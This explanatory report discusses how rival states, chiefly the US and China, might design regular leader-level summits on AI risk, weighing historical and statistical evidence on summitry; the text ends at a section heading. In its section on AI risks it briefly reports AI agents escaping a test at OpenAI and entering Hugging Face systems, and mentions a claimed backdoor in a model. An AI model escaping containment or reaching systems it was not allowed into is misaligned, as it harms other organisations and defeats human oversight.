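# Scheduled leader-level dialogue between rival states on AI risk: design and effectiveness

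## What scheduled leader-level dialogue is and what it is meant to do

Scheduled leader-level dialogue is a series of meetings between heads of state or government on a timetable agreed in advance. Rival states can use it to bring a subject back to their leaders regularly, in quiet periods as well as in crises. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent candidate for such dialogue. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that two years had passed by then since the last official US-Chinese talks on the subject.

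Meetings between rulers are very old, but for centuries rulers mostly left negotiation to ambassadors and foreign ministries. In *The prime minister as world statesman*, Reynolds attributes the return to meeting in person to air travel, which shortened the journey, weapons of mass destruction, which made the meetings seem necessary, and the mass media, which brought news of them to the general public. The term "summit" comes from Winston Churchill, who spoke of "a parley at the summit" in February 1950.

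### Kinds of summit

A summit is a face-to-face meeting between the top leaders of two or more states. An Oxford definition discussed in American Foreign Relations' *Summit Conferences* also requires that leading powers take part and that they seek broad agreement, which rules out purely ceremonial visits. Druckman and Wallensteen (2017), in *Summit Meetings*, require only an in-person meeting at the highest executive level, with a handshake. They count 103 such meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014, including both the three-day Tehran conference of 1943 and an encounter of about ten minutes between Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin in Brisbane in 2014. This broad definition is useful for counting summits but less useful for designing a series of them, because leaders can do things in three days that they cannot do in ten minutes.

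Berridge (2015), in *Diplomacy*, a standard textbook, divides summits more usefully, into serial summits, ad hoc summits and the high-level exchange of views.

- **Scheduled summits** are what Berridge calls serial summits: each meeting belongs to a regular series. Caramerli (2012), in *Summitry Diplomacy*, summarises the case for them from an earlier edition of the textbook. The participants know the rules and usually know each other, so they can negotiate seriously, and the public gets less excited because the meetings happen often.
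- **One-off summits**, the ad hoc class, centre on a single meeting. They leave room for ceremony and free conversation, which can improve the atmosphere between two governments.
- **High-level exchanges of views** are more modest. Many now take place at the edge of a larger gathering such as the G20 or the UN General Assembly, and the ten minutes in Brisbane fit this description.

The classes can overlap. A conversation at the G20 may be part of a series if the two governments decided beforehand to use it that way, and two state visits in the same year may be unrelated. A practical test is whether the next meeting stays scheduled even if the current one goes badly. If it doesn't, the governments are holding one-off summits.

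Most experience with fixed calendars for leaders' meetings comes from partner states. The British government helped to design one for the European Community in 1973–75 and, according to the historian Young, wrestled with the frequency, organisation and atmosphere of the meetings. The result was the European Council, a system of regular summits among states that already shared institutions and laws. Regular summits seem to be the form best suited to negotiation, but rivals have used them less than any other. Druckman and Wallensteen see much to gain from published schedules and a fixed meeting place, but they add that the leading nuclear powers had never achieved such regularity.

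### Leaders among the other levels of contact

Leaders' meetings are the highest level of a much larger set of contacts. The Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS, 2023) describes international working parties that operate constantly, specialised ministers who meet regularly, and heads of state and government who meet to find ways out of conflicts. Dialogue on AI adds two more groups. Technical experts from companies, universities and government institutes can compare how they test models and what went wrong in accidents. Unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call Track II, bring together scholars and other specialists who can try out ideas at little political risk because they do not speak for their governments. Xiao argues that expert forums such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety already discuss many of the technical questions, and that the main obstacles are political.

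Xiao, deputy director of a security-policy centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also describes an "expertise-authority gap". Companies and specialists hold much of the knowledge about the most advanced AI systems, while governments have the power to make policy and manage a national crisis. The gap is widest at summits, where leaders have the most authority but usually the least technical knowledge.

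Practitioners disagree about whether heads of state should discuss questions on which they lack expertise. At the conference behind the Stanley Center's *Chicago Presummit 2012 Policy Memo*, which dealt with NATO, some analysts thought it silly to ask them to, and others took a different view. The sceptics have good arguments. As Caramerli reports them, heads of government attend less closely to detail than diplomats do, are under constant time pressure and care a good deal about publicity. They are also the final authority, so when time runs short they cannot refer a question upward. They may then break off the talks, or concede too much in order to have something to show. Caramerli considers conceding too much worse, since it is hard to reverse.

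Governments deal with this weakness mainly by preparing. A sherpa, the senior official who prepares a summit on a leader's behalf, settles as much as possible beforehand and narrows the rest to a few choices. Preparation can go so far that little remains to decide. *Summits Should Not Just be for Crises*, from the British defence institute RUSI, complains that officials had drafted most of the final communiqué before the leaders met. Too little preparation does more harm. A summit on Syria between the leaders of Iran, Turkey and Russia produced little beyond headlines, which Stiles, in *The Helsinki Effect*, blames on a lack of trust and preparation. He still reserves the final breakthrough for leaders. This division of labour matters more than usual on AI, because a president can decide whether the other side's experts may see the results of tests for dangerous model behaviour, but won't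 decide how to run those tests.

### Four jobs for a series

How leaders spend a meeting depends on what they want from it. Druckman and Wallensteen place the functions of summits on a spectrum from instrumental, where leaders solve concrete problems themselves, to expressive, where their meeting signals a will to cooperate and their administrations solve the problems. In between, leaders approve agreements that others have negotiated, or start processes that may lead to agreements later. A series of summits on AI risk can serve four functions, each of which relies on something that lower-level talks lack.

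A scheduled meeting can move a negotiation forward because officials who could otherwise leave a hard question open must bring their leader an answer, or an explanation, by a known date. Experienced European Union officials openly rely on this tactic, which a press account listed by European Sources Online describes as "call a summit, impose a deadline and force them to keep talking". Berridge also treats deadlines, along with raising the level of the talks, as sources of diplomatic momentum. The Reagan-Gorbachev summits are the main example between rivals. The drawback, which Caramerli reports, is that a leader who must announce something by a set date is easier to pressure.

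**Clarifying intentions.** Repeated meetings let a leader compare what the other said last time with what the other's government has done since, and ask about any difference in person. A single conversation doesn't allow this check. An official quoted by Reynolds said that Tony Blair would leave talks with George W. Bush before the Iraq war sure that Bush had accepted his points, then realise a few hours later that Bush had not. If close allies can misread each other like that, rivals have more reason to distrust a single impression. According to an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, John F. Kennedy went to Vienna in 1961 partly to warn Nikita Khrushchev about the dangers of miscalculation. Reynolds thinks the meeting had the opposite effect and prompted Khrushchev to place missiles in Cuba.

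**Preparing for incidents.** An incident channel is an agreed route by which one government can tell another about a serious AI incident at any time. It only works if agencies report faults that they would rather keep to themselves. Security services have reasons to refuse, and a science or foreign ministry usually cannot make them comply, but a leader can. Xiao suggests that the two governments start by naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and later build fuller crisis communication on top of these. She describes this as a confidence-building measure, a limited step that makes a rival's conduct easier to predict. The channel has to function between summits, but it is up to the leaders to order its creation and to ask at their next meeting whether anyone has used it.

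**Authorising verification.** Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping a commitment. For AI, it might involve letting foreign inspectors into a data centre or showing them records of how a company trained a model. Military commands, intelligence agencies and ministries could each veto such access, and only the leader has authority over all of them. Even the leader's consent may not be enough, because private companies own many of the sites and records, and in some countries access would also require a change in the law.

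A series need not do all four jobs, and they require different preparation. Leaders need a draft text to move a negotiation forward, but they may clarify their intentions better without one. Governments that don't decide which jobs a series should do will find it hard to judge whether it worked.

### The AI risks on the table

Security talks between rivals cover the risks of AI misuse and malfunction, along with a military danger. The International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of advanced AI into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. Xiao borrows this scheme, placing effects on employment and on children in the systemic group, and discusses the military danger separately.

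Misuse by non-state actors is the simplest case. A criminal gang could use an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in the computers that run a power grid. Xiao sees the clearest opportunity for early cooperation here and considers cyberattacks and biological misuse the logical starting points.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. A limited example occurred in July 2026, when AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test at OpenAI and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xiao stresses that a Chinese model, released openly by the firm Z.ai, helped contain the incident. People regained control, so the incident fell well short of the worst case, but it shows that a fault in one company's test can become another organisation's emergency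 within days.

Military use of AI could escalate a crisis. An AI early-warning system might mistake a harmless launch for an attack when two countries are already on edge, and the government that receives the warning may have minutes to decide whether it is real. Xiao extends the worry to cyber operations that an AI system carries out without anyone intending them, because the victim could easily think they were deliberate. Loss of control then becomes a military danger too, since an escaped agent inside a foreign defence network would look much like an attack to the country being defended.

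Governments with competing AI programmes disagree about a great deal. Xiao lists American export controls and threats of sanctions, American suspicions that Chinese firms had copied capabilities from US models, and a Chinese claim to have found a backdoor in an American model. Rival governments can still share an interest in avoiding particular outcomes. Neither side gains if a terrorist group acquires a biological weapon or a false alarm starts a war, and an AI system that nobody controls is no safer for the country that built it than for its rival.

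Two states that share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome must still settle who bears the burden of avoiding it. Slower testing delays a laboratory's work, and each government would like the other's laboratories to be delayed more. Sharing details of a dangerous software flaw helps the rival protect its networks, but it can also reveal what the sharing government's spies know. The two sides therefore have something to bargain over, but also reason to suspect that the other's safety proposal is an attempt to gain an advantage. On this point, Xiao, writing from a Chinese institution, faults Washington for pressing restrictions while it asks for talks and Beijing for not having published its own agenda.

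### Outputs and effects

A summit's public outputs are deliverables (the specific results that the governments planned to announce) and readouts (each government's own account of the conversation). A series is effective when it leads governments, armed forces or companies to act differently than they would have without it. An announcement can be a step towards such a change, but many announcements produce none. The AsiaN's *Talking at the Top* observes that even some of the best-known summits produced no lasting outcome, and that more frequent meetings may lower the value of each.

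| Job | Example of an output | Example of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a negotiation | A joint statement sets a date for concluding talks | Officials give up a position they had long defended, and both sides carry out the terms |
| Clarifying intentions | Both readouts describe a frank exchange | A government drops a military plan that rested on a misreading of its rival |
| Preparing for incidents | The leaders announce an incident channel | A government reports a fault that it would earlier have hidden |
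| Authorising verification | The leaders promise to allow inspections | Inspectors enter a site and report what they find |

Even when states change their conduct after a series of meetings, the meetings may not be the cause. Young holds that regular summits helped the European Community out of its economic troubles of the 1970s, but testing that claim would require knowing how the Community would have fared without them. The cause is harder to identify between rivals, because better relations can produce both the meetings and the agreements. Druckman and Wallensteen suggest that once summits become routine, their number may only indicate the state of relations between two powers and no longer influence it. The most useful evidence is therefore dated and specific: what officials had already settled before the leaders fixed the meeting, which instruction a leader gave there, and whether conduct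 also changed on comparable issues that the leaders never discussed. A period without an AI crisis is weak evidence by itself, since such periods also occur between governments that do not talk.

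## Whether regular summits between rivals have reduced conflict

Nobody has shown that regular meetings between rival leaders make conflict less likely. Druckman and Wallensteen, who made the most direct statistical test, found that American and Soviet or Russian leaders met more often when their countries were fighting wars, and that the meetings did not reduce the wars. This is weaker evidence against summits than it sounds, because of what the two researchers counted as conflict and because leaders choose when to meet. Critics also argue, on grounds that don't depend on statistics, that meeting a rival has drawbacks that often outweigh the benefits.

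### What a meeting can cost

A leader can make a concession to a rival just by agreeing to meet. The Christian Science Monitor's *Helsinki*, written after Trump met Putin there in 2018, reports that planners of earlier summits worried about this when the rival was a regime that Washington and its allies were trying to isolate. Malis and Smith (2020), in *State Visits and Leader Survival*, use American diplomatic visits from 1960 to 2013 to estimate that a meeting with the US president, in either country, lowered a foreign leader's risk of losing office by 50 to 70 per cent.

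Their explanation starts from the president's limited time. He meets a foreign leader in the hope of some later favour, so he would waste his time meeting one who is about to lose power. The foreign leader's opponents at home don't know exactly how strong their leader is. When they see the visit, they conclude that a well-informed foreign government expects him to last, and some give up plans to challenge him. The effect was greatest for the leaders who looked least desirable as partners for Washington, as a critic of meetings with hostile regimes would fear.

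Leaders value such meetings enough to make concessions for them. Malis and Smith recount that in 1978 the British government advised the Queen that a state visit was a "mandatory" part of an arms deal with the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceausescu. Across their sample, governments voted more often with the United States at the UN and bought more American goods in return for American visits. Their later article, *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy* (2024), models the bargaining over public shows of support. A government that promises a rival several meetings in advance can no longer demand a separate concession for each one.

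However, regular meetings should confer less legitimacy than rare ones. Malis and Smith write that visits matter most when observers least expect them. Everyone expects the fourth meeting of an agreed series, so a leader's opponents learn little from it. Refusing to meet also puts little pressure on a state with nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, such as China or the former Soviet Union. The objection is stronger against a sudden, lavish summit with an isolated ruler than against a working meeting between two established powers.

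Elected leaders may also concede too much because they need a success to take home. Burton Yale Pines made this argument in *Superpower Summitry and Its Perils* (1984), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, when Ronald Reagan was under pressure to meet the Soviet leader Konstantin Chernenko. Pines argued that American press coverage raises hopes before a summit and that presidents raise them further for domestic gain. If the meeting is nearly over and there is still no result, the president is tempted to make reckless concessions. Soviet leaders controlled their own press and faced no penalty for going home with nothing. Pines's main example is the 1972 Moscow summit, where he thought Richard Nixon was so determined to bring back SALT I, the first US-Soviet agreement limiting strategic nuclear weapons, that he negotiated hastily and left loopholes for the Soviets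 to exploit.

Some evidence supports the first half of this argument. Simon (2012), in *The political and economic consequences of the summit diplomatic activity*, a dissertation on the more than 2,000 summits that American presidents have attended since the Second World War, found that a summit can give a president's approval ratings a small boost that soon fades. Presidents therefore have a reason to attend whatever terms they get. But the boost is small, and Pines wanted summits to be better prepared, not abolished. He called for careful planning, a detailed agenda and final drafts of anything the president would sign. Most of the thirteen summits he reviewed were also one-off meetings, so a president who left without an agreement had no next meeting in view. If the next date is already fixed, a president can say that talks will continue. He still faces a freer press and an election, so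 a fixed schedule reduces the imbalance Pines described but does not remove it.

The third charge is that a rival can use talks to gain time. Pines argued that simply going to a summit made Americans feel less urgency about their security, while Soviet military programmes continued as before. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Diplomatic Strategies* (Nurullayev and Ray, 2018) suggests that an authoritarian government might like this arrangement because it gives up little by negotiating and gains a public stage on which to denounce the other side's demands. In the paper's regressions on 93 crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from the end of the Second World War to 1978, clearly communicated military commitment was associated with better outcomes for the United States than high-level negotiation was.

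Nurullayev and Ray's result is weak evidence about regular summits, though. They scored each outcome against American strategic interests, so they did not test whether negotiation left both countries safer. They studied only crises, and they counted meetings of ministers among "high-level negotiations." Governments may also have tended to negotiate in the crises where a threat of force was least likely to work, which would make negotiation look less effective than it was.

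A rival gains time from talks only if the other government stops doing something while they go on. If that government keeps its own defences and programmes running until it sees the rival's conduct change, a stalling rival gains little more than publicity. This takes discipline, because leaders who have invested in a relationship dislike admitting that nothing has come of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Summing Up the Trump Summits* similarly defends summits, arguing that they can defuse crises and produce agreements, and that the danger comes from expecting too much of them without enough preparation or follow-up.

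These objections came up again in May 2026, when the Trump administration announced plans for AI talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would look for best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. Semafor reported the reactions of three senators. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former State Department officer, wanted more detail but thought the two most powerful countries needed some baseline relationship. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks as a way to agree on parameters.

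Blumenthal's worry about theft applies more to what American experts might reveal than to whether the presidents should meet. Two presidents can agree that criminals should not get dangerous models without disclosing how to build one. A joint technical test is riskier, since people who examine a model closely may learn things its developer wants to keep secret. The objection therefore justifies strict limits on technical exchange, but it would count against the whole series of meetings only if nothing useful could be done within those limits.

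### Seventy-two years of meetings and wars

Druckman and Wallensteen studied whether meetings between the leaders of the two largest nuclear powers changed the course of armed conflict. They counted the meetings in each year from 1943 to 2014, about 100 in all, and found them very unevenly spread. The leaders did not meet in 30 of the 47 years that Druckman and Wallensteen assign to the Cold War. From 1990 they met about every four months, with a peak of eight meetings in 2010.

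To measure conflict, the authors used the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records an armed conflict when fighting over government or territory involves a state on at least one side and kills at least 25 people in battle in a year. They counted the conflicts each power took part in during the year before the summits, the year of the summits and the year after. To measure cooperation, they counted UN Security Council resolutions. Both powers hold a veto there, so a resolution passes only if both support it or choose not to block it.

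They then calculated correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Near 1, two quantities rise and fall together; near 0, they have no straight-line relationship; near −1, one rises as the other falls. If summits led to peace, one would hope for a weaker or even negative correlation between summits and wars in the following year.

| Wars compared with number of summits | Year before | Same year | Year after |
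|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet or Russian wars, 1943–2014 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| American wars, 1943–2014 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Russian wars, after the Cold War | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| American wars, after the Cold War | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Russian wars, after the Cold War, one-year lag | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| American wars, after the Cold War, one-year lag | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Years with more summits also had more wars, and summits correlated about as strongly with the wars after them as with the wars before them. Nearly all of this correlation comes from the period after 1990. For the Cold War, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.39. Druckman and Wallensteen concluded that wars prompted the leaders to meet and that the meetings then made little difference to the wars.

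Summits at first seemed to be associated with more cooperation, since leaders met more often in years when the Security Council passed more resolutions (a correlation of 0.67). But both also rose when Moscow was at war, and the researchers think those wars explain the correlation. Their test of this gave a one-tailed p-value just under 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the explanation is best treated as a plausible guess.

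In the last two rows of the table, Druckman and Wallensteen compared the number of summits in one year with the number of wars a year later, and the correlations dropped, especially for the United States. They read this as a fall in conflict over time and suggest a "sleeper effect", in which summits reduce conflict after a delay. But a lower correlation means only that the number of summits in one year is a poorer guide to the number of wars in the next. A country could fight as many wars as before while the correlation halved. The lagged correlations are also still positive. Druckman and Wallensteen themselves call any dampening of conflict short-lived, since wars had become more frequent again by the time of the next summit.

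The study offers three possible reasons why summits changed so little. Leaders and their staffs were cautious, especially during the Cold War, when they feared that a small mistake might lead to nuclear war. The meetings may have been largely symbolic and mattered mainly by making officials work faster, as happened on the treaty on intermediate-range missiles after the 1986 Reykjavik summit. Leaders may also like each other less once they get to know each other. None of these reasons has been tested, but the second would matter a good deal to anyone designing a series of summits, because the summits' effects would appear months or years later, in negotiations that the study did not measure.

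### How far the result reaches

Druckman and Wallensteen counted wars in which either power fought, whoever the enemy was. Washington and Moscow never fought each other in the seventy-two years covered, so the study could not test whether summits prevented a war between them. The count includes a Russian campaign in Chechnya, although the United States was not a party to it, but would exclude a dangerous misunderstanding between the two nuclear forces unless people died in battle. Such misunderstandings matter more for AI risk than wars like the one in Chechnya, and the count would not show the effect of even a perfect system for handling them.

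Four-fifths of the meetings also took place after the Cold War, when the two governments were trying to become partners. The study therefore covers fewer than 25 meetings from the more than four decades of open rivalry. The strong correlations come from the friendlier period, when both counts may have risen for separate reasons, which would make them correlate even if neither affected the other. Presidents met Russian leaders 2.75 times a year under Bill Clinton, 3.6 times under George W. Bush and 4 times under Barack Obama, and the United States spent most of the years after 2001 fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq.

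The results also depend on the kind of meeting. After the Cold War, only about a quarter of the encounters were bilateral; most took place at the UN, the G8, the G20 or the Asia-Pacific economic summit, APEC. When Druckman and Wallensteen split the sample, American wars had correlations of about 0.6 with the multilateral meetings, while Russian wars had almost none. The correlations for bilateral meetings were weak, ranging from −0.27 to 0.37. American wars are unlikely to have prompted the multilateral meetings, since the G20 meets on its own timetable whether or not a member is at war. The study also gives every encounter the same weight, however short.

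The most serious omission is arms control, which Druckman and Wallensteen leave as a question for further research, even though it is the field in which summits between the United States and the Soviet Union have their best claim to success. They class the 1987 Washington summit, where Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the missile treaty, as symbolic because officials had negotiated the text beforehand. The classification is fair by their criteria, but it means their statistics treat a summit that produced a major treaty as just another meeting to compare with that year's wars.

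The paper's claim that regular schedules would bring gains appears in a footnote and rests on the example of the European Union. None of the paper's correlations tests this claim. The closest thing to a scheduled meeting in its data is an encounter at the G20, where other governments chose the date and the two leaders had little time alone together.

### Leaders choose when to meet

Even with a better measure of conflict, comparing years with and without summits could mislead. Leaders may meet because relations have become dangerous, so the years with summits could show more conflict even if every summit helped.

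An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose two rivals have ten tense years and ten calm ones. Without a summit, a tense year brings 10 military incidents and a calm year brings 3. A summit prevents 2 incidents in a tense year and 1 in a calm year. The leaders meet more often when they are worried, so they hold summits in 8 of the tense years and only 2 of the calm ones.

| | Years with a summit | Incidents in each | Years without a summit | Incidents in each |
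|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense years | 8 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Calm years | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| All years | 10 | 6.8 on average | 10 | 4.4 on average |

Summits reduced incidents in both kinds of year and cut the total over twenty years from 130 to 112. But years with a summit averaged (8 × 8 + 2 × 2) ÷ 10 = 6.8 incidents, while years without one averaged (2 × 10 + 8 × 3) ÷ 10 = 4.4. Somebody who looked only at the bottom row would see about 50 per cent more incidents in summit years and could wrongly conclude that summits made things worse.

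An analyst who knew which years were tense could correct the mistake by comparing tense years only with each other. That is difficult because leaders act on intelligence reports and private fears that no dataset contains. Comparing conflict before and after each meeting doesn't solve the problem either. If a summit kept a quarrel from getting worse, the level of conflict would be the same before and after, which is what Druckman and Wallensteen found. They acknowledge that conflict might have escalated further without the meetings, but it is impossible to tell from their data whether it would have.

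Selection can also make summits look more effective than they are, since better relations can bring about both the meeting and the progress credited to it. This error and the opposite one can both occur in the history of a single rivalry, so researchers can't correct for selection just by assuming that summits did better than the raw figures suggest.

Research on visits and political survival has the same difficulty. In *A global game of diplomacy*, Malis and Smith (2019) give two reasons why leaders who receive visits tend to stay in power: foreign leaders prefer to visit those who are already secure, and the visit then discourages opponents. Their later statistical work compared leaders who looked similarly strong on public measures, but their theory assumes that the visitor knows things the public does not. If so, part of the 50 to 70 per cent reduction may reflect visitors choosing leaders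 who were likely to last anyway, and the legitimacy conferred by a visit would have a smaller effect than that figure suggests.

Fehrs (2024), in *The Cold War Tango*, built a dataset of when American and Soviet leaders sought summits and found that the leaders' time in office and job security mattered more than strategic or economic concerns. This suggests that some of the timing had little to do with how dangerous relations were, which would make the effect of summits easier to measure. However, a leader who feels insecure at home may behave differently towards a rival whether or not they meet, which complicates the measurement.

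A working paper by Khalifa and a co-author examines whether official visits to and from the United States affect the outbreak of conflict, using a statistical method meant to account for the possibility that conflict also affects the visits. Their theoretical model predicts that visits are more likely to deter conflict in non-democratic countries than in democratic ones. However, they count visits by secretaries of state as well as presidents, and most countries in such data are not rivals of the United States.

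Summits held on a fixed calendar would offer a cleaner test than any of these methods. If dates are set long in advance, whether the leaders meet doesn't depend on how tense relations are, and researchers can compare meetings held in good and bad times. This advantage is lost if governments cancel whenever relations sour. Researchers should therefore count every planned meeting, including those that didn't take place, or the record will cover only periods when the two sides got on well enough to talk.

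### Other evidence on leaders' meetings

The statistical study of summits began with Johan Galtung's *Summit Meetings and International Relations* (1964). Galtung looked at meetings of leaders and foreign ministers between 1941 and 1961. He expected few meetings between the blocs when the world was highly polarised and the outcome of talks was hard to predict. The years from 1948 to 1955 fitted this expectation, but Druckman and Wallensteen are suspicious of how neatly they fitted. Galtung ended his period of bloc formation in May 1955, and the great powers held their first summit of the era that July. When he chose his dates, he already knew that the blocs had not met at the summit during the worst years, so his choice comes close to assuming the result.

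Thompson and Modelski (1977), in *Global Conflict Intensity and Great Power Summitry Behavior*, retested Galtung's hypotheses with less room for judgement. They counted only meetings of chief executives, 124 of them among the five major powers from 1948 to 1971, and measured tension mainly by yearly changes in world military spending. Most of the hypotheses received little or no support. The relationships they did find were weak, and they concluded that summits must be understood in the wider context of world politics. If tension does not reliably explain when great powers meet, the invented example above, in which it explains a great deal, may overstate the selection bias for that period.

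A US government study held at the Reagan Library reviewed the five meetings between American and Soviet leaders from 1955 to 1967. Relations moved between relaxation and crisis several times in those years, and the study also concluded that the meetings had little overall effect on these swings. Five irregular meetings in twelve years are weak evidence about a regular series, but they do show that face-to-face contact was not enough by itself to keep relations steady.

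Simon's results are more favourable. She found that summits slightly improved relations between the United States and the countries whose leaders the president met. With developing countries, summits were also associated with more trade and more American aid, though not with more foreign direct investment. Most of the meetings she studied were with allies or partners, so they provide limited evidence about rivals. More surprisingly, she found that summits in general had stronger effects during the Cold War than afterwards. This could be because, as Druckman and Wallensteen suggest, a leaders' meeting adds little when two countries deal with each other at many levels, but more when other contact is restricted.

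Researchers have also studied whether a leader's visit can prevent an attack. In *Making it personal*, McManus (2018) examined visits by leaders of major powers to weaker states from 1950 to 2007 and found that they deterred challenges against the host states. The effect was particularly strong when the visitor also made many supportive statements and the host had a defence pact with a major power. By appearing in person, the visitor stakes his own reputation on the promise of support. In later work on American visits, McManus and Sendinç found that only the president's visits deterred attacks. Visits by the vice president, secretary of state or secretary of defence increased the risk that deterrence would fail. McManus and Sendinç attribute this to lesser gestures drawing attention to a lack of resolve.

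These are visits to states under a major power's protection, so they do not show that meetings between rivals prevent conflict. A president visits a threatened ally to warn a third country, but usually visits a rival to reassure it or strike a bargain. The reasoning about reputation might still apply to rivals. Leaders could find it more embarrassing to abandon a limit on some use of AI if they had announced it themselves than if a ministry had. And if one side begins sending a minister to meetings meant for leaders, the other may take it as a loss of interest. Both suggestions are extrapolations that no one has tested on rivals.

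Reviews of the field leave open whether meetings between leaders reduce conflict. In *Does UNGA Matter?*, Patel (2023) surveyed research on face-to-face diplomacy and found that a visit raised foreign approval of the visiting leader by 2.3 percentage points on average, and that studies associated state visits with exports 8 to 10 per cent higher. She left the question of whether such diplomacy can make the difference between war and peace to future research. In *When heads of government and state (HOGS) fly*, Moyer, Meisel and colleagues (2025) introduced the first global dataset of leaders' foreign visits, partly because earlier research had neglected how these visits affect conflict between states.

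A government deciding today whether to hold a series of summits cannot justify it by predicting fewer wars. It can ask whether there is a specific decision that only the leaders can settle, and whether settling it would be worth the legitimacy and political pressure that a meeting brings. If Simon's Cold War result arose because the rivals had little other contact, the early meetings of a series should matter most, since officials on the two sides hardly talk at that stage. Later meetings may then add less because the first ones got the officials working together.

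## Setting the calendar and protecting it from crises

If the early meetings of a series matter most, two governments have good reason to hold the first few close together and space out the later ones. They also have to choose the locations and decide who sets the dates. They need a plan in case one leader is too angry to attend, because the best-known breaks in talks between rivals followed events not on the agenda: a spy flight, an invasion and a visit to Taiwan.

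### How often leaders should meet

The longer the interval between meetings, the more AI will have changed when the leaders next discuss it. One measure of this change is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI agents can complete. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in July 2026 that this time doubles roughly every four to seven months for software tasks.

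If task length doubles every *d* months and leaders meet every *t* months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) between meetings. The table applies this formula to both ends of the panel's range and adds a column for faster progress than the panel estimated.

| Interval between meetings | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
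| 6 months | 4-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 16-fold | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |

Suppose that AI agents can do tasks that take a full eight-hour working day when the leaders first meet. If task length doubles every four months, agents could do tasks of about 23 hours six months later and 64 hours, or eight working days, after a year. If one meeting is cancelled, task length grows 8-fold before the leaders meet again in a half-yearly series and 64-fold in an annual one.

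Task length is only a rough proxy for risk. The panel's estimate concerns software, and a model that can write code for a week without help may be no better at helping someone make a pathogen. Danger also depends on who can use a model, whether its developer lets anyone download it, and how quickly defenders repair the weaknesses it can find. The panel warned separately that reliable methods of control were lagging behind. An eightfold increase in task length therefore does not imply an eightfold increase in danger, but it is a better guide to how much of a leader's last briefing will be out of date.

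Leaders can't solve the problem just by meeting more often. They have few days to spare for any one country, and the same small group of officials prepares every meeting. If leaders met every three months, those officials would have to start on the next summit before ministries had carried out the instructions from the last one. Leaders would also feel pressure to announce something at each meeting, even if they had nothing to announce. Even quarterly meetings would be too slow for an incident that develops over a weekend.

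Six months is a reasonable starting interval. It gives officials time to test a proposal and report on it, and at the faster end of the panel's range it keeps the change between meetings below threefold. American and Russian leaders met more often than every six months after the Cold War, though mostly for short conversations at larger gatherings. A working group of officials and experts can meet every month or two to keep the leaders' briefings current. Once that group works well, the leaders could move to annual meetings without losing much.

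### Dates, places and larger gatherings

With fixed dates, neither leader has to ask for a meeting, and everyone notices if one is missed. But a fixed date may arrive before officials have anything ready, or fall during an election campaign. If the leaders instead choose the next date at the end of each meeting, they can match it to the progress of the work, but after a bad meeting neither wants to be the first to suggest another. A sensible compromise is to agree on a two-week window for each of the next four meetings and let the sherpas pick the exact days about three months ahead.

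Organizers should also check both countries' calendars for major holidays. The international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 coincided with the Lunar New Year, China's biggest holiday, as NBC News noted in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. One participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent".

**Alternating between capitals** helps keep a series of meetings going, because a leader who has received a visit owes one in return. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev met in Moscow in 1972, in Washington in 1973 and in Moscow again in 1974. Meeting in a capital also lets the host call in any minister or technical agency at short notice. However, a visit to a rival's capital is an obvious meeting to cancel in a quarrel, because it is the most ceremonial kind and gives the visitor's critics the most to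 object to.

Meeting in a neutral city avoids most of the ceremony, and neither leader appears to be seeking the other's favor. Vienna hosted American and Soviet leaders in 1961 and 1979, and Geneva did so in 1985. But both delegations work far from their own experts, and no one owes a return visit. The two governments could alternate capitals by default and name a neutral city in advance as a fallback. A leader who could not defend a trip to the rival's capital that month could then move the meeting there instead of cancelling it.

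**Meetings attached to APEC or the G20** are even easier to arrange. Other governments choose the date, both leaders have reasons to attend anyway, and a conversation on the margins does not look like a concession. But the leaders may have under an hour, which must also cover trade and several regional crises. They may also skip the summit. Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025 but, as Tanner and colleagues mention, the United States skipped the leaders' part of the APEC summit there. A month later neither leader went to the G20 in Johannesburg, so a series that relied on the G20 would have lost its meeting for that year. Both gatherings are unusually convenient in 2026 because China hosts APEC and the United States hosts the G20, but the hosts change every year.

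AI therefore needs its own series of meetings, or at least a guaranteed place in a bilateral series. Leaders can still use the larger gatherings for a short extra conversation, for example to settle a single point the working group has referred to them.

The last choice is a **rule for extraordinary meetings**. Without one, a leader who asks for an urgent conversation may seem to be panicking or looking for publicity, and the other leader may spend days deciding what the request means. The rule could let either side ask for a call between leaders within two days and a meeting within three weeks, if its sherpa first sends a short account of what happened. Three weeks is feasible, since Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986 about three weeks after Gorbachev suggested it. An extraordinary meeting should not replace the next regular one, or a government could use a minor alarm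 to postpone a discussion it disliked.

### What deadlines do to a negotiation

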